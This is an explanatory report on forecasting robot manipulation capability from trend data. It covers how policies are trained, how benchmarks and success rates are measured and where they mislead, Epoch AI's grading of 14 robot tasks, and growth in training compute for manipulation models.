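# Forecasting robotics capability progress from trend data

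## How robots learn tasks and what a forecast of their progress needs

Forecasting robotics capability from trend data means measuring what robots could do at different dates or after different amounts of training, fitting a curve to the measurements, and extending it past the last one. The robots measured are mostly ones that learn to handle objects. Large-scale training of such robots began only a few years ago, so the curves are short. Industrial robots are much older, but Capuano, Pascal and colleagues observe in *Robot Learning* (2025) that more than sixty years after Unimate, an early factory arm, debuted, robots have still not fully entered the unstructured world that people live in.

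### Scripted robots and learned policies

Most factory robots follow a script. One example is an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times (Rivière and Denain, 2026, *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research institute Epoch AI). Such an arm may well use sensors, because welding to the required precision often takes feedback control (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*). The task stays manageable because engineers design the workspace together with the robot and work out the likely variations in advance.

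A robot that learns uses a policy instead of a script. A policy is a trained program that turns the robot's sensor readings into movements. It is a function π that takes an observation o (camera images, joint angles) and returns an action a (where each joint should go next), and the robot's computer evaluates it repeatedly as the robot moves. Training adjusts the numbers inside π, called its parameters, until the outputs resemble good behaviour, so nobody has to write a rule for a movement such as grasping a sleeve.

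### Folding a shirt

Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026) is an unusually complete account of one such training project. The company, which hosts open-source AI models, taught a pair of robot arms to fold T-shirts. The robot had two grippers, three cameras and joint-angle sensors, but no sense of touch. People taught it by teleoperation, or steering a robot remotely. An operator moved a pair of small 3D-printed arms and the robot's arms copied the motion, while a computer recorded the images, joint angles and commands thirty times a second. Working at eight stations with more than 25 different shirts, the operators recorded 5,688 examples of the task, called demonstrations. These lasted about 83 seconds on average and about 131 hours in total.

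Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats every recorded moment t as an exercise with a known answer: given the observation o_t, produce the action a_t that the operator chose. Training looks for the parameters θ that make the recorded actions most probable, which amounts to minimising

L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(a_t | o_t),

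with the sum running over all moments of all demonstrations. This quantity is the loss. As *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025) makes explicit, it is a surrogate for the thing the engineer wants, the expected rate of success at the task.

Shirts add a complication because two operators may grasp a sleeve at different points, and the average of two good grasps can miss the sleeve. Hugging Face's model therefore learned a distribution of possible actions. It uses a technique called flow matching, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into one of the valid grasps.

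A policy is tested in rollouts, each of which is one attempt at the task. The success rate is the share of rollouts that complete the task, and the error rate is the remainder. The shirt-folding policy produced 30 actions at a time, enough for one second of motion, and computed the next batch while the arms carried out the current one. A policy trained by imitation is fragile because an early slip can leave the shirt in a state that the demonstrators rarely produced, and *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes that another error is more likely there. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds on a finding that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task in continuous control, whereas in discrete settings such as language they grow polynomially or not at all. Executing actions in batches reduces the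 problem when the physical system is well behaved. Hugging Face also addressed it by having operators watch the policy run, take over when it failed, demonstrate the recovery, and add the recording to the training set.

Hugging Face trained its first two policies on all the demonstrations. They succeeded in 40% and 20% of rollouts, but never when the shirt started crumpled. The team then assembled 1,200 demonstrations that used a consistent technique, some of them new, and trained further on those, giving more weight to the moments that advanced the fold. The best resulting policy succeeded in all ten rollouts that began with a flat shirt and eight of the ten that began with a crumpled one. Because 20 rollouts is a small sample, 18 successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 72% to 98%, using the team's statistical method, a 90% Clopper-Pearson interval.

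Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error against a score for success, so it can find actions that no operator demonstrated. It commonly follows imitation learning as a second stage. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* described this pattern in 2019. According to Gammelli and colleagues, reinforcement learning in its standard form needs a great many attempts, learns one task at a time, and works poorly when the score comes rarely or late. For example, a score that arrives only after a minute and a half of folding gives little indication of which movement went wrong.

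In this report, self-practice means improvement from the robot's own attempts, rather than from human demonstrations alone. Those attempts can take place in a simulator, which saves time on a real robot, but a policy trained in simulation tends to perform worse on a real robot. Roboticists call this loss the sim-to-real gap. The attempts can also take place in a world model, which is a learned model that predicts what a robot will see after an action. Hugging Face judged that neither simulators nor world models could yet reproduce crumpling fabric reliably, so it paid for hours of human work instead.

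### Starting from broad training

Hugging Face built the shirt-folding policy by fine-tuning π0 and π0.5, two models from the company Physical Intelligence, which means that it continued their training on its own demonstrations. Both are robot foundation models, which are policies pretrained on broad data and then adapted to particular robots or tasks. Rivière and Denain cite a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, over 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated rollouts, in which a fine-tuned pretrained model matched or beat single-task models on nearly every task. If broad training helps with many tasks at once, growth in shared data may help forecast progress on all of them.

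π0.5 is also a vision-language-action model, a robot foundation model built on a model already trained on images and text. Its larger part, with 2 billion parameters, combines the camera images, the joint angles and the words "fold the t-shirt", and a smaller part of 300 million parameters converts the result into motion. The historical example is RT-2, from 2023. According to *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), its predecessor RT-1 scaled up imitation learning, and RT-2 added pretraining on images and text from the web, which let a real robot respond to a wider vocabulary.

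Definitions of vision-language-action models differ a little. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) requires a system to contain at least one large pretrained vision or language model. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) requires images and instructions as inputs, and excludes systems that only select from a set of ready-made skills. Anyone who plots the growth of these models has to choose a definition, since it determines which systems go on the chart.

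### Why handling objects is harder than moving around

Manipulation is handling objects, such as by grasping, inserting, folding or pouring them. Navigation is finding a way from place to place, and locomotion is the physical movement involved, including keeping a legged robot upright. Progress in one is weak evidence of progress in the others. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* reports that some robots can outrun the fastest human sprinter, while an AI-enabled robot will still struggle to tie a shoe.

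Part of the difference is that manipulation tolerates less error than navigation. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 cm off when crossing a room, but not when grasping a glass. Manipulation also involves more contact. A robot crossing a room mostly avoids touching things, whereas a gripper has to hold an object firmly without crushing it, and each touch changes the position of the object it must handle next. Cloth is an extreme case because it folds and stretches. The robot maker Figure, quoted in BGR's *China's Robot Schools Are Training Humanoids To Fold Clothes And Wipe Tables*, says that with towels "there's no fixed geometry to memorize" and that a slight slip of a finger can make the material bunch or fall. Contact is also hard to simulate, so navigation policies transfer from simulation to reality more reliably than manipulation policies.

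Robots can do some contact tasks without sensing force. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence's robots inserted a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras, after training on more demonstrations. The designer of the household challenges that included these tasks had assumed they would need a sense of force, and he says he "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do.

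### The links in a trend forecast

In a trend forecast for robots, inputs grow over time, performance on some test rises with the inputs, and the test result is used as a proxy for usefulness, meaning work that someone would pay for or rely on. The inputs are demonstrations, model size and training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Performance is usually a success rate, but it can also be a time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a system completes at a stated success rate.

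A trend in calendar time is often an exponential, N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) counted 4 research papers on foundation models for robots in 2021 and 2,172 by the end of 2024. That is a factor of 543, or about nine doublings in three years, so the count doubled roughly every four months. Three more years at the same pace would bring the total to about 1.2 million papers, which is implausible. The formula can't predict when the growth will end because it doesn't include what causes it.

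A trend in inputs is usually a power law. The version for data that Sartor and Thompson set out is L(D) = (A/D)^α, where D is the amount of data, A is a constant and α is the scaling exponent, which sets how fast the error falls. A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law. Suppose a policy fails in 40% of rollouts after 1,000 demonstrations and α is 0.5 (an invented value, chosen for easy arithmetic). Each fourfold increase in data then halves the error rate. No date appears anywhere in this law. To get one, the forecaster has to add an assumption about how quickly the data will grow, and a great deal hangs on it:

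| Demonstrations | Error rate | Years needed if the data double every year | Years needed if 1,000 demonstrations arrive every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 20% | 2 | 3 |
| 16,000 | 10% | 4 | 15 |
| 64,000 | 5% | 6 | 63 |

If the data doubles every T years, the error rate falls exponentially, halving every T/α years, which here is every two years. If the same amount of data is added each year instead, progress looks similar for three years and then nearly stops. This is a realistic concern because, as Sartor and Thompson note, teleoperation data grows only with the time people spend operating robots, which is less than 24 hours per robot per day. A forecast can therefore use the right scaling law and still be wrong by decades if the data stops growing exponentially.

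The law can also fail while the inputs keep growing. Some versions include a constant for error that no amount of data removes, and a curve fitted far above that floor may not show where it is. Quantity is also an imperfect measure of data. *FoldNet++* (2026) describes a shirt-folding policy that did worse after fine-tuning on 1,000 real demonstrations, sampled evenly from start to finish, than with simulated data alone. Hugging Face's rise from 40% to 90% came from further training on a set about one-fifth the size of the original, and the company concludes that data quality mattered most. But fine-tuning on the curated set without the extra weighting and a changed way of encoding movements reached only 40%, so the large gain required the combination. A law based on the number of demonstrations would not have predicted that gain.

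Finally, test results can be a poor guide to a robot's usefulness, even when inputs and scores both follow the forecast. A score applies only to a particular test. In the simulated tasks of *FabricBench* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 98% of attempts at lifting a piece of silk but 36% of attempts at folding a T-shirt. A household robot is also of little use without transfer, which means success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Rivière and Denain found that developers seldom demonstrate it. Tests also reach saturation when scores come so near the maximum that they no longer separate systems, and *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* adds that people start to cheat once a benchmark becomes widely accepted.

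Companies' own figures need the same care. The start-up Sunday tested its robot Memo in 20 homes in the autumn of 2026, where it handled 1,860 garments. 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, relays the company's figure that 99.8% of the task time needed no teleoperation. Because this is a share of time, it doesn't show how many garments ended up properly folded. Gobano Robotics, a French firm, claims a 99.5% success rate over an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry. Popular Science adds that the robot handled towels at 68% of a human worker's pace, so whether it is worth buying depends on wages, the price of the machine and how many hours a day it can run.

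## Measuring robot capability and comparing it across years

Small samples make one year's score hard to compare with the next year's. If a policy completes 17 of 20 rollouts, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 62% to 97%. If next year's policy completes 19 of 20, its interval runs from about 75% to almost 100%. The intervals overlap so much that the results would be weak evidence of progress.

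To tell apart two policies with true success rates p₁ and p₂, a tester needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

rollouts of each. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Telling 90% from 95% takes about 430 rollouts per policy. At the 83 seconds that Hugging Face's operators needed per shirt, that is ten hours of folding for each policy, without counting the time to crumple the shirts again. Telling 98% from 99% takes about 2,300 rollouts, so progress becomes more expensive to measure as robots approach the reliability that buyers want.

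### What a success rate leaves out

Under a success rate, a robot that drops the last of five cups scores the same as one that never moves. Many tests therefore add partial credit. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes an online service that lets researchers run their policies on ten real robots. The service splits each task into stages worth ten points in total. For opening a drawer, a robot gets two points for reaching it, three for turning the gripper towards the handle, four for pulling the drawer open and one for moving the arm back. It loses half a point for each retry. π0.5 never succeeded at placing three books on a shelf, yet it averaged 60% of the available points.

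*PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), which presents a toolkit for assessing partial progress, reports a similar pattern for π0.5 on a set of real-robot tasks called RoboDojo. The policy got a quarter of the way through the task in 85% of rollouts and halfway in 61%, but finished it in only 17%.

Success rates and partial-credit scores can show different trends because a task only counts as a success if every step goes right. If a task has ten steps and a policy gets each one right with probability q, its success rate is q¹⁰, which is 3% when q is 0.7, 35% when q is 0.9, and 90% when q is 0.99. Steady improvement on the individual steps would therefore look like years of failure followed by a sudden rise. Partial credit shows the improvement earlier, but the designers choose how to award points, and a half-folded shirt may be worth nothing to its owner.

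Robot speed is usually reported relative to a human worker's. Rivière and Denain, in the Epoch AI survey, found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people. They do not regard this as the main obstacle to deployment, because a robot can work 20 hours a day or while its owner is out. But success rates also depend on how much time the robot is allowed. One system they cite inserted four types of computer connector with 100% success, at 27 seconds per insertion, and a short enough time limit would have turned those successes into failures.

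Interventions per hour measure how much human attention a robot needs. According to Rivière and Denain, a DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. Those figures imply about five bad folds, or one every five hours, and none of them stopped the robot. A robot that jams whenever it fails would have needed a person each time. Even 24 hours without an intervention is consistent with a true rate of up to one every eight hours, at 95% confidence.

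These measures show transfer only if the testers change something that the policy saw in training. They can swap the objects, move the robot to another workstation or alter the lighting, and then compare the result with the score under unchanged conditions.

### The Toyota comparison

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, is a good example of what careful measurement requires. It compares policies that were pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and then fine-tuned for individual tasks with policies of the same design trained on each task from scratch. The demonstrations came partly from the institute's own data and partly from public datasets.

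For each task, policy and condition, the team generally ran 50 rollouts on real robots and 200 in simulation. The testers on the real robots switched between policies in random order and did not know which one was in control. To give each policy the same starting point, they overlaid a reference photograph on the live camera image and moved the objects until the two matched.

Three of the eight real tasks were short and included in the pretraining data, while the other five were long and new, such as coring and slicing an apple. Under ordinary conditions, the fine-tuned pretrained policy had a significantly higher success rate than single-task policies on two of the three familiar tasks and two of the five new ones. Partial-credit scores distinguished the policies on four of the five new tasks. In setting a breakfast table, a pretrained policy fine-tuned on 15% of the task's demonstrations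 beat a single-task policy trained on all of them.

Pretraining helped most when conditions changed. In simulation, the fine-tuned policy was significantly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under ordinary conditions, and on 10 of 16 when the team varied conditions such as lighting, textures and camera positions. Testing only under ordinary conditions would have missed most of the benefit. Pretraining without fine-tuning helped much less, and on the real tasks it was never significantly better than training from scratch.

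The fine-tuned policy succeeded in only 33.5% of simulated attempts to turn a cup upside down, because in 89 of 200 rollouts the robot never left its starting position. In another task, turning a mug the right way up, policies scored higher on real robots than in simulation. The simulator stopped each rollout at a fixed time, and when the team applied the same cut-off to the real recordings, the real success rate fell to a level similar to the simulated one.

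The Toyota team warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise, since effects are often small and samples usually smaller than theirs. By the formula above, even 50 rollouts per policy reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more when success rates are near 50%. The team's own intervals also leave out variation between training runs, though training the same policy again could produce a better or worse one. Human judgement adds a little more error. When a separate group checked about 27% of the real rollouts, its verdicts on success differed from the original ones in 2.31% of cases, which is more than the failure rate of a robot that succeeds 99% of the time.

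The team deliberately made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates of around 50%. This makes differences between policies easier to see, but it leaves the absolute success rate with little meaning for anyone building a trend. If another laboratory tunes its tasks the same way and reports 50% in 2028, comparing the two numbers will show no progress even if robots have improved enormously.

The person who arranges the objects on the table can also affect the result. Yakefu and colleagues compared testers who had recorded the demonstrations, newcomers who had read only the instructions, and developers trying to get a good score. The developers found favourable positions for the objects and placed them there in a seemingly random way, which raised the success rate. The newcomers' results were unstable because they only sometimes chose such positions by accident. RoboChallenge now uses reference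 images much like Toyota's.

### Simulated benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark fixes the tasks and scoring so that results from different years can be compared. Benchmarks are easier to run in simulation, because a computer can reset the scene exactly and run thousands of rollouts, but how well simulated scores predict real ones has to be tested separately.

LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks from 2023, became a standard test for vision-language-action models. Researchers commonly use four of its suites, with ten tasks each. By May 2026, *See What Matters* (2026) described LIBERO scores as highly saturated. High scores did not mean the models could handle similar tasks in general. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) explains that a LIBERO test normally keeps the instruction, objects, surroundings and goal from training, and changes only the starting positions slightly. A policy can therefore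 do well by staying close to movements it has already learned.

Two tougher versions of LIBERO appeared in October 2025. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies the tasks in seven ways, including the camera angle, the robot's starting posture and the wording of the instruction. In one recorded failure, a reworded instruction referred to a dark-coloured dish and the model picked out the cookies instead. LIBERO-PRO changes the objects, their positions, the wording or the task itself. According to *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), LIBERO-PRO's standard procedure uses 200 rollouts for each published score for a suite and type of change. At a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way.

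Policies improved at different rates on different disturbances. In May 2026, *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* reported a method that scored 98.3% on LIBERO-Plus under changed lighting, but 69.7% with a moved camera and 66.0% from a new starting posture. The lighting test was close to saturation, while the camera and posture tests had plenty of room for improvement. An average over all seven disturbances would hide this difference, and it would flatten gradually as one score after another reached its ceiling.

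LIBERO-PRO's history is more confusing. *HexaShell* (October 2026) found that the best score on the official leaderboard was 53%, but the leaderboard listed only vision-language-action models. Other papers reported between 94% and 98.8%, mostly for systems in which a general-purpose AI model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directs the robot by writing code or calling tools. These papers tested different selections of tasks and changes. *HexaShell* calculated 96.0% for one such system, ASPIRE, running on GPT-6 Astra, over two types of change. *RoboAuto* (2026) reported 65.6% for ASPIRE over 83 settings from several benchmarks, compared with 87.4% for its own program-writing system. A trend line from 53% to 98.8% would look steep, but it would be misleading because the two scores measure different things.

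General models have nevertheless improved at simulated robot tasks. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) gives a leaderboard for the simulated version of RoboDojo, dated 24 October 2026, on which GPT-6 Astra, with no specialised system around it, completed 22.48% of tasks on average, up from 0.88% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5. Systems that wrap a general model in robot-control tools reached about 50%, and PyRUA-REAL itself reached 84.42%, although the entries did not all use the same random starting conditions. On the precision tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored only 4%. In February, Rivière and Denain had expected off-the-shelf models to help mainly with the cognitive parts of a task, such as deciding where objects belong and keeping track of a plan. These results suggest that a chart limited to vision-language-action models can now miss the strongest systems.

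Newer benchmarks already change the test conditions. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports that the average score of OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, fell from 64.6% to 33.9% under the changed conditions. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) applies each disturbance at three strengths. The success rate of GR00T N1.7, an Nvidia model, fell from 63% to 46% to 29% as the camera moved further from its usual position. Noise in the robot's sense of its own gripper position cut the rate from 59.5% to 16.5%, but adding distracting objects raised it from 72% to 81.5%. Tests at several strengths could stay useful longer than tests that give a single score, because testers can increase the disturbance when policies master the mild version.

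Scores on a saturated benchmark can't be compared directly with scores on its replacement. The usual solution is to run some of the same policies on both tests and use their results to link the two sets of scores, much as statisticians link price indexes when the basket of goods changes. The link is only approximate, because performance drops more for some policies than for others under harder conditions. The performance of Toyota's pretrained policies, for instance, fell less than that of its single-task policies.

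On other simulated tests, the best scores are still far below the maximum. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, a contest on simulated household tasks, the best entry completed 12.4% of the held-out tests and satisfied about 26% of the goals when partial credit is counted (BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* labels these results provisional). Holding tests out was a useful precaution, since Huawei's entry, for example, scored 12.8% on the public validation set but 7.6% on the held-out set.

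The widely repeated 88% failure rate for robots doing household tasks may come from this contest. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, attributes the figure to Stanford's AI Index, and the best BEHAVIOR entry failed 87.6% of the time. If so, the figure describes simulated robots in one contest in November 2025, not humanoid robots working in people's homes.

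### Shared tests on real robots

Real-robot benchmarks avoid the doubts about simulation, but they are slow and expensive to run, so their results cover only short periods. Table30, the first benchmark on RoboChallenge, is the most useful of them for measuring a trend because it has results for several generations of models on the same tasks. Its 30 tasks are done on or around a table and range from stacking bowls to plugging in a network cable. Each policy gets ten rollouts per task.

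In the generalist track, a developer trains one model on many tasks, which is closer to what a household robot would need than a separate policy for each chore. π0, released in October 2024, succeeded in 9% of rollouts, and π0.5, from April 2025, succeeded in 17.67%. In June 2026, the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* reported 45% for Alibaba's Qwen-RobotManip, eight points ahead of DM0, another recent model.

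These three scores reflect how people prepared the models as well as the models themselves. College volunteers prepared the π0 and π0.5 entries using about 50 demonstrations per task, while Qwen's developers tuned their own model. When RoboChallenge's staff fine-tuned π0.5 for each task separately with all the available data, it scored 42.67%. This change in preparation raised its score by 25 points, nearly as much as the 27 points that separate π0.5 from Qwen-RobotManip in the generalist track. A logistic curve, which starts slowly, steepens and then levels off towards 100%, would pass through 90% in the spring of 2028 if fitted to the three scores, but that date would partly reflect differences in preparation.

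The choice of tasks matters as much. The five entries at Table30's launch averaged a 42% success rate on simple pick-and-place tasks, 8% on tasks with soft objects, and 5% on tasks where the robot must remember what it has already done. Yakefu and colleagues considered the simple tasks largely solved for π0.5, which reached about 90% on some of them. Every model would have had a higher average on a benchmark with more pick-and-place tasks and fewer soft-object tasks. Differences in task selection help explain why π0.5 scores about 43% on Table30 but 17% on RoboDojo's real tasks.

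RoboChallenge results also depend on developers being honest. Developers run the model on their own computers and send commands to the robots over the internet, so the organisers cannot verify which model is in control. A developer could secretly use a different model for each task, or even a human operator. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge this and encourage participants to publish their models and code.

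*RoboDojo* (2026) adds a human baseline. Its real-robot test has 18 tasks on three types of robot, with 180 rollouts per policy, and experts with over 1,500 hours of practice each attempt the same tasks by teleoperation. Their scores show what the arms and grippers can do under skilled control, so if the experts score high and a policy scores low, the problem is probably the policy rather than the hardware. If later editions keep the same robots, the gap between policies and experts will be easier to interpret than a policy's score alone.

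Two newer projects are meant to run for longer and in more places. *ManipulationNet* (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, 2026) proposes a worldwide set of real tasks for tracking long-term progress, with one track for physical skills and another for reasoning about a task. *RoboColosseum* (2026) spreads four types of robot over several sites. It compares five vision-language-action models with three general AI systems, both without adapting them to the tasks and after controlled fine-tuning. The controlled fine-tuning directly addresses the problem with the Table30 series, because every model is fine-tuned under the same rules.

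### Why rankings do not give a trend

RoboArena ranks policies through pairwise comparisons instead of fixed tasks. Volunteers at different laboratories run two policies on the same task and say which did better. *RoboArena* (2025) describes more than 600 of these pairwise episodes with seven policies, and reports that the resulting ranking was more accurate than one from conventional centralised testing.

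A rating system turns the individual verdicts into a ranking. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the probability that policy A beats policy B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. The computer chooses the ratings that best match the recorded results. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends tournaments of this kind because they need relatively few expensive robot runs, and because a changing stream of tasks from many people makes it hard to tune a policy to the test.

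The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 200 points to every policy's rating would leave all the predictions the same. A rating of 1,500 therefore has no meaning outside its own pool. Keeping an old policy in the pool as a fixed reference partly solves this, because newer policies' gains can then be measured against it from year to year.

Even so, the gain would not measure how often a robot succeeds. Suppose that volunteers always prefer the policy that completes the task, and that rounds in which both policies succeed or both fail do not count. A policy with a 2% success rate would then beat one with a 1% rate about twice as often as it lost. A policy with a 95% rate would have almost the same advantage over one with a 90% rate. Both gaps come to between 120 and 130 Elo points, although only the robots in the second pair might succeed often enough to be worth buying.

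Yakefu and colleagues draw a related distinction between stability (a model gets the same score when tested again) and fairness (the models' ranking stays the same). A blind comparison can be fair even on a day when poor lighting makes every model perform worse, but measuring a trend also requires stability.

Rankings can also be manipulated. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes teams that volunteered as RoboArena evaluators and often left assigned comparisons unfinished. If a team drops the comparisons that its own policy is losing, the completed ones will make that policy look better than it is.

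### Epoch AI's list of 14 tasks

Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a laboratory can reset and repeat. Rivière and Denain instead asked how close robots were to doing 14 useful jobs, and graded the best system they could find for each in February 2026. They considered reliability, speed, cost and transfer, and excluded robots that follow scripts or need a remote operator.

| Grade | Meaning | Tasks in February 2026 |
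|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assemble IKEA furniture; cook simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects precisely; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the required skills with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sort packages on a conveyor belt; fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom |
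| Pilot deployment | Robots do the job in a limited area or role | Transport a person inside a building; deliver food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the job commercially and meet safety and quality standards | Pick and place items of varying fragility and weight; manoeuvre underwater |

All three navigation tasks had reached at least pilot deployment. Among the other 11, which mostly involve manipulation, only warehouse picking had.

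Engineers can design a warehouse around the robot, as they do a factory. Amazon's Vulcan arm stores and retrieves items as varied as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and requests human help in the rare cases it cannot handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, apparently unloads heavy boxes faster than people do, though an employee has to move the robot to the right place. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain estimated that robots in such warehouses are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%.

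For parcel sorting, the main evidence was an hour of unedited video from Figure. Its humanoid turned packages so that a scanner could read their barcodes, and it handled soft packages more gently than boxes. Figure claimed 95% accuracy, but the robot worked about four times slower than an average employee. Figure did not show it handling other types or sizes of package.

Laundry had the most evidence and the widest range of results. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans, and one of its models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. DYNA's machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with 99% passing the quality check. Laundry was graded "validated in lab", lower than the towel results alone would suggest, because the task as defined also includes trousers, sweaters and sheets, and no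 company had deployed a robot commercially for that whole range.

Laundry is also the task where the most has changed since February, at least according to the companies. Humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry “solved”* (2026) relays Sunday's July announcement that its ACT-2 model folded laundry with 99% success in homes it had never seen. The company's trial in 20 homes followed in the autumn. If independent tests confirmed the July figure, that trial would be a good reason to move the task up to pilot deployment. The start-up Generalist claims similar success for its GEN-1 model on a broader set of skills. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) adds that the model can respond to disruptions with moves it did not learn in training. A 99% success rate on chosen tasks is far above the 52% that Physical Intelligence's robots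 averaged on a set of household challenges, but the tasks are different, so the two figures cannot form a trend either.

### Turning repeated grades into a trend

If the same people graded the same 14 tasks every February, the grades would show changes that no single benchmark captures. The simplest summary is a count of the tasks that have reached a given level. In 2026, 4 of the 14 tasks had reached pilot deployment or better, and 7 had at least been validated in the laboratory. For the 11 tasks outside navigation, the counts were 1 and 4. Averaging the grades as numbers from one to five would be less sound, because the step from laboratory success to a pilot may be much harder than the step before it. Graders could also use the public record to extend the series back to 2024 and 2025, provided they ignored everything that came after the year they were grading.

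The wording of the tasks would have to stay fixed across years, because small changes in their conditions could produce a trend by themselves. Epoch's cooking task requires a robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Without that condition, Rivière and Denain might have placed it one grade higher, since robots have already grilled meat, made a sandwich and cooked an omelette. The laundry task allows a robot to take up to ten times as long as a person and excludes shirts that need unbuttoning. With only 14 tasks and five grades, grading one task too generously also changes the share of tasks at that grade by about seven percentage points.

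A list like this is also biased toward tasks that robots have already been filmed attempting, because Rivière and Denain chose tasks partly for having enough demonstrations or deployments to assess. Over the years, the list would track tasks that already attracted robotics work in 2026, and progress on those may well be faster than on physical work in general.

Much of the evidence on robot capability comes from companies that choose what to publish. If a policy succeeds with probability p and the company films k attempts, the chance of recording at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A policy that works one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A video of that success shows that the task is possible, but almost nothing about how often the policy works. Long unedited recordings, such as Figure's one-hour video of a robot handling parcels, are much better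 evidence, though a company can still pick the best hour.

Selection of this kind would raise every year's grades, and it could also distort the trend because it probably does not stay constant. When more companies compete for investors and film more attempts, the first successful video of a task will appear earlier, even if the policies are no better. This especially affects lists that record only first successes, such as the household challenges that Physical Intelligence's robots attempted. A Scientific American headline reported that robots beat these challenges within months, but their average success rate was about 52%, so they failed nearly half the time. In a yearly assessment, graders could reduce the problem by asking each company for a fixed number of consecutive rollouts, in a place and with objects that the graders choose.

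## Growth in training compute and robot data

Training compute is easier to compare across years than success rates, because a floating-point operation is the same unit in every laboratory. Epoch AI has estimated training compute for robot manipulation models released between June 2018 and June 2025, and for the largest AI models of any kind over roughly the same years. Robot data has no common unit, and its apparent growth depends heavily on whether recordings of people are counted as robot data.

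### Epoch AI's compute series

Epoch AI's researchers collected robot models from two public reading lists, two robotics experts and their own database, and added a few notable works missing from these sources. They kept only models whose developers had tested them on a real manipulation task, and could estimate training compute for 26. They fitted a trend to the 14 models that were among the five largest to date when they came out. Many models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, are missing because the researchers could not estimate compute to within a factor of about 30 for most works.

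The trend is a straight line through the logarithm of compute, which means a constant growth rate. It rises from 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in January 2018 to 2.3 × 10²⁴ in August 2025. The yearly growth follows by arithmetic:

(2.3 × 10²⁴ / 2.7 × 10¹⁹)^(1/7.6) ≈ 4.5

That is a doubling time of about five and a half months. The trend line for frontier models, the largest of any kind, stood at 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in August 2025, which gives the roughly 100-fold gap that Epoch AI reports. At 4.5 times a year, manipulation models would need about three years to grow a hundredfold. This three-year lag is also calculated, and it matches the frontier trend line, which passed 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in September 2022. The gap was not closing, since the frontier trend line grew nearly fivefold a year.

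All of these figures are imprecise. The 90% confidence band for manipulation models in August 2025 runs from 5.7 × 10²³ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 21. The frontier line is 18 to 390 times as high as the ends of this range, which puts manipulation models two to four years behind. Lines drawn between opposite corners of the band give growth rates of 2.7 and 7.7 times a year.

The steepness also depends heavily on a few early models. Only four of the 14 predate 2022, and they qualified automatically because the dataset held fewer than five models at the time. One of them, CLIPort from 2021, used about 1/300 as much compute as OpenAI's Rubik's cube robot of 2019. A least-squares fit to the ten leading models since May 2022 gives growth of about 1.7 times a year, with a 90% interval from roughly 0.6 to 5, so those ten points are consistent with either a plateau or the long-run trend.

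### What counts as robot compute

The largest total in the series is 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, shared by two Google systems from the summer of 2022, Inner Monologue and PaLM-SayCan. Essentially all of that compute went into training the language model PaLM, which PaLM-SayCan used without further training for the robot. Epoch AI calls PaLM-SayCan a major outlier, and its total is about 90 times the trend value for its date.

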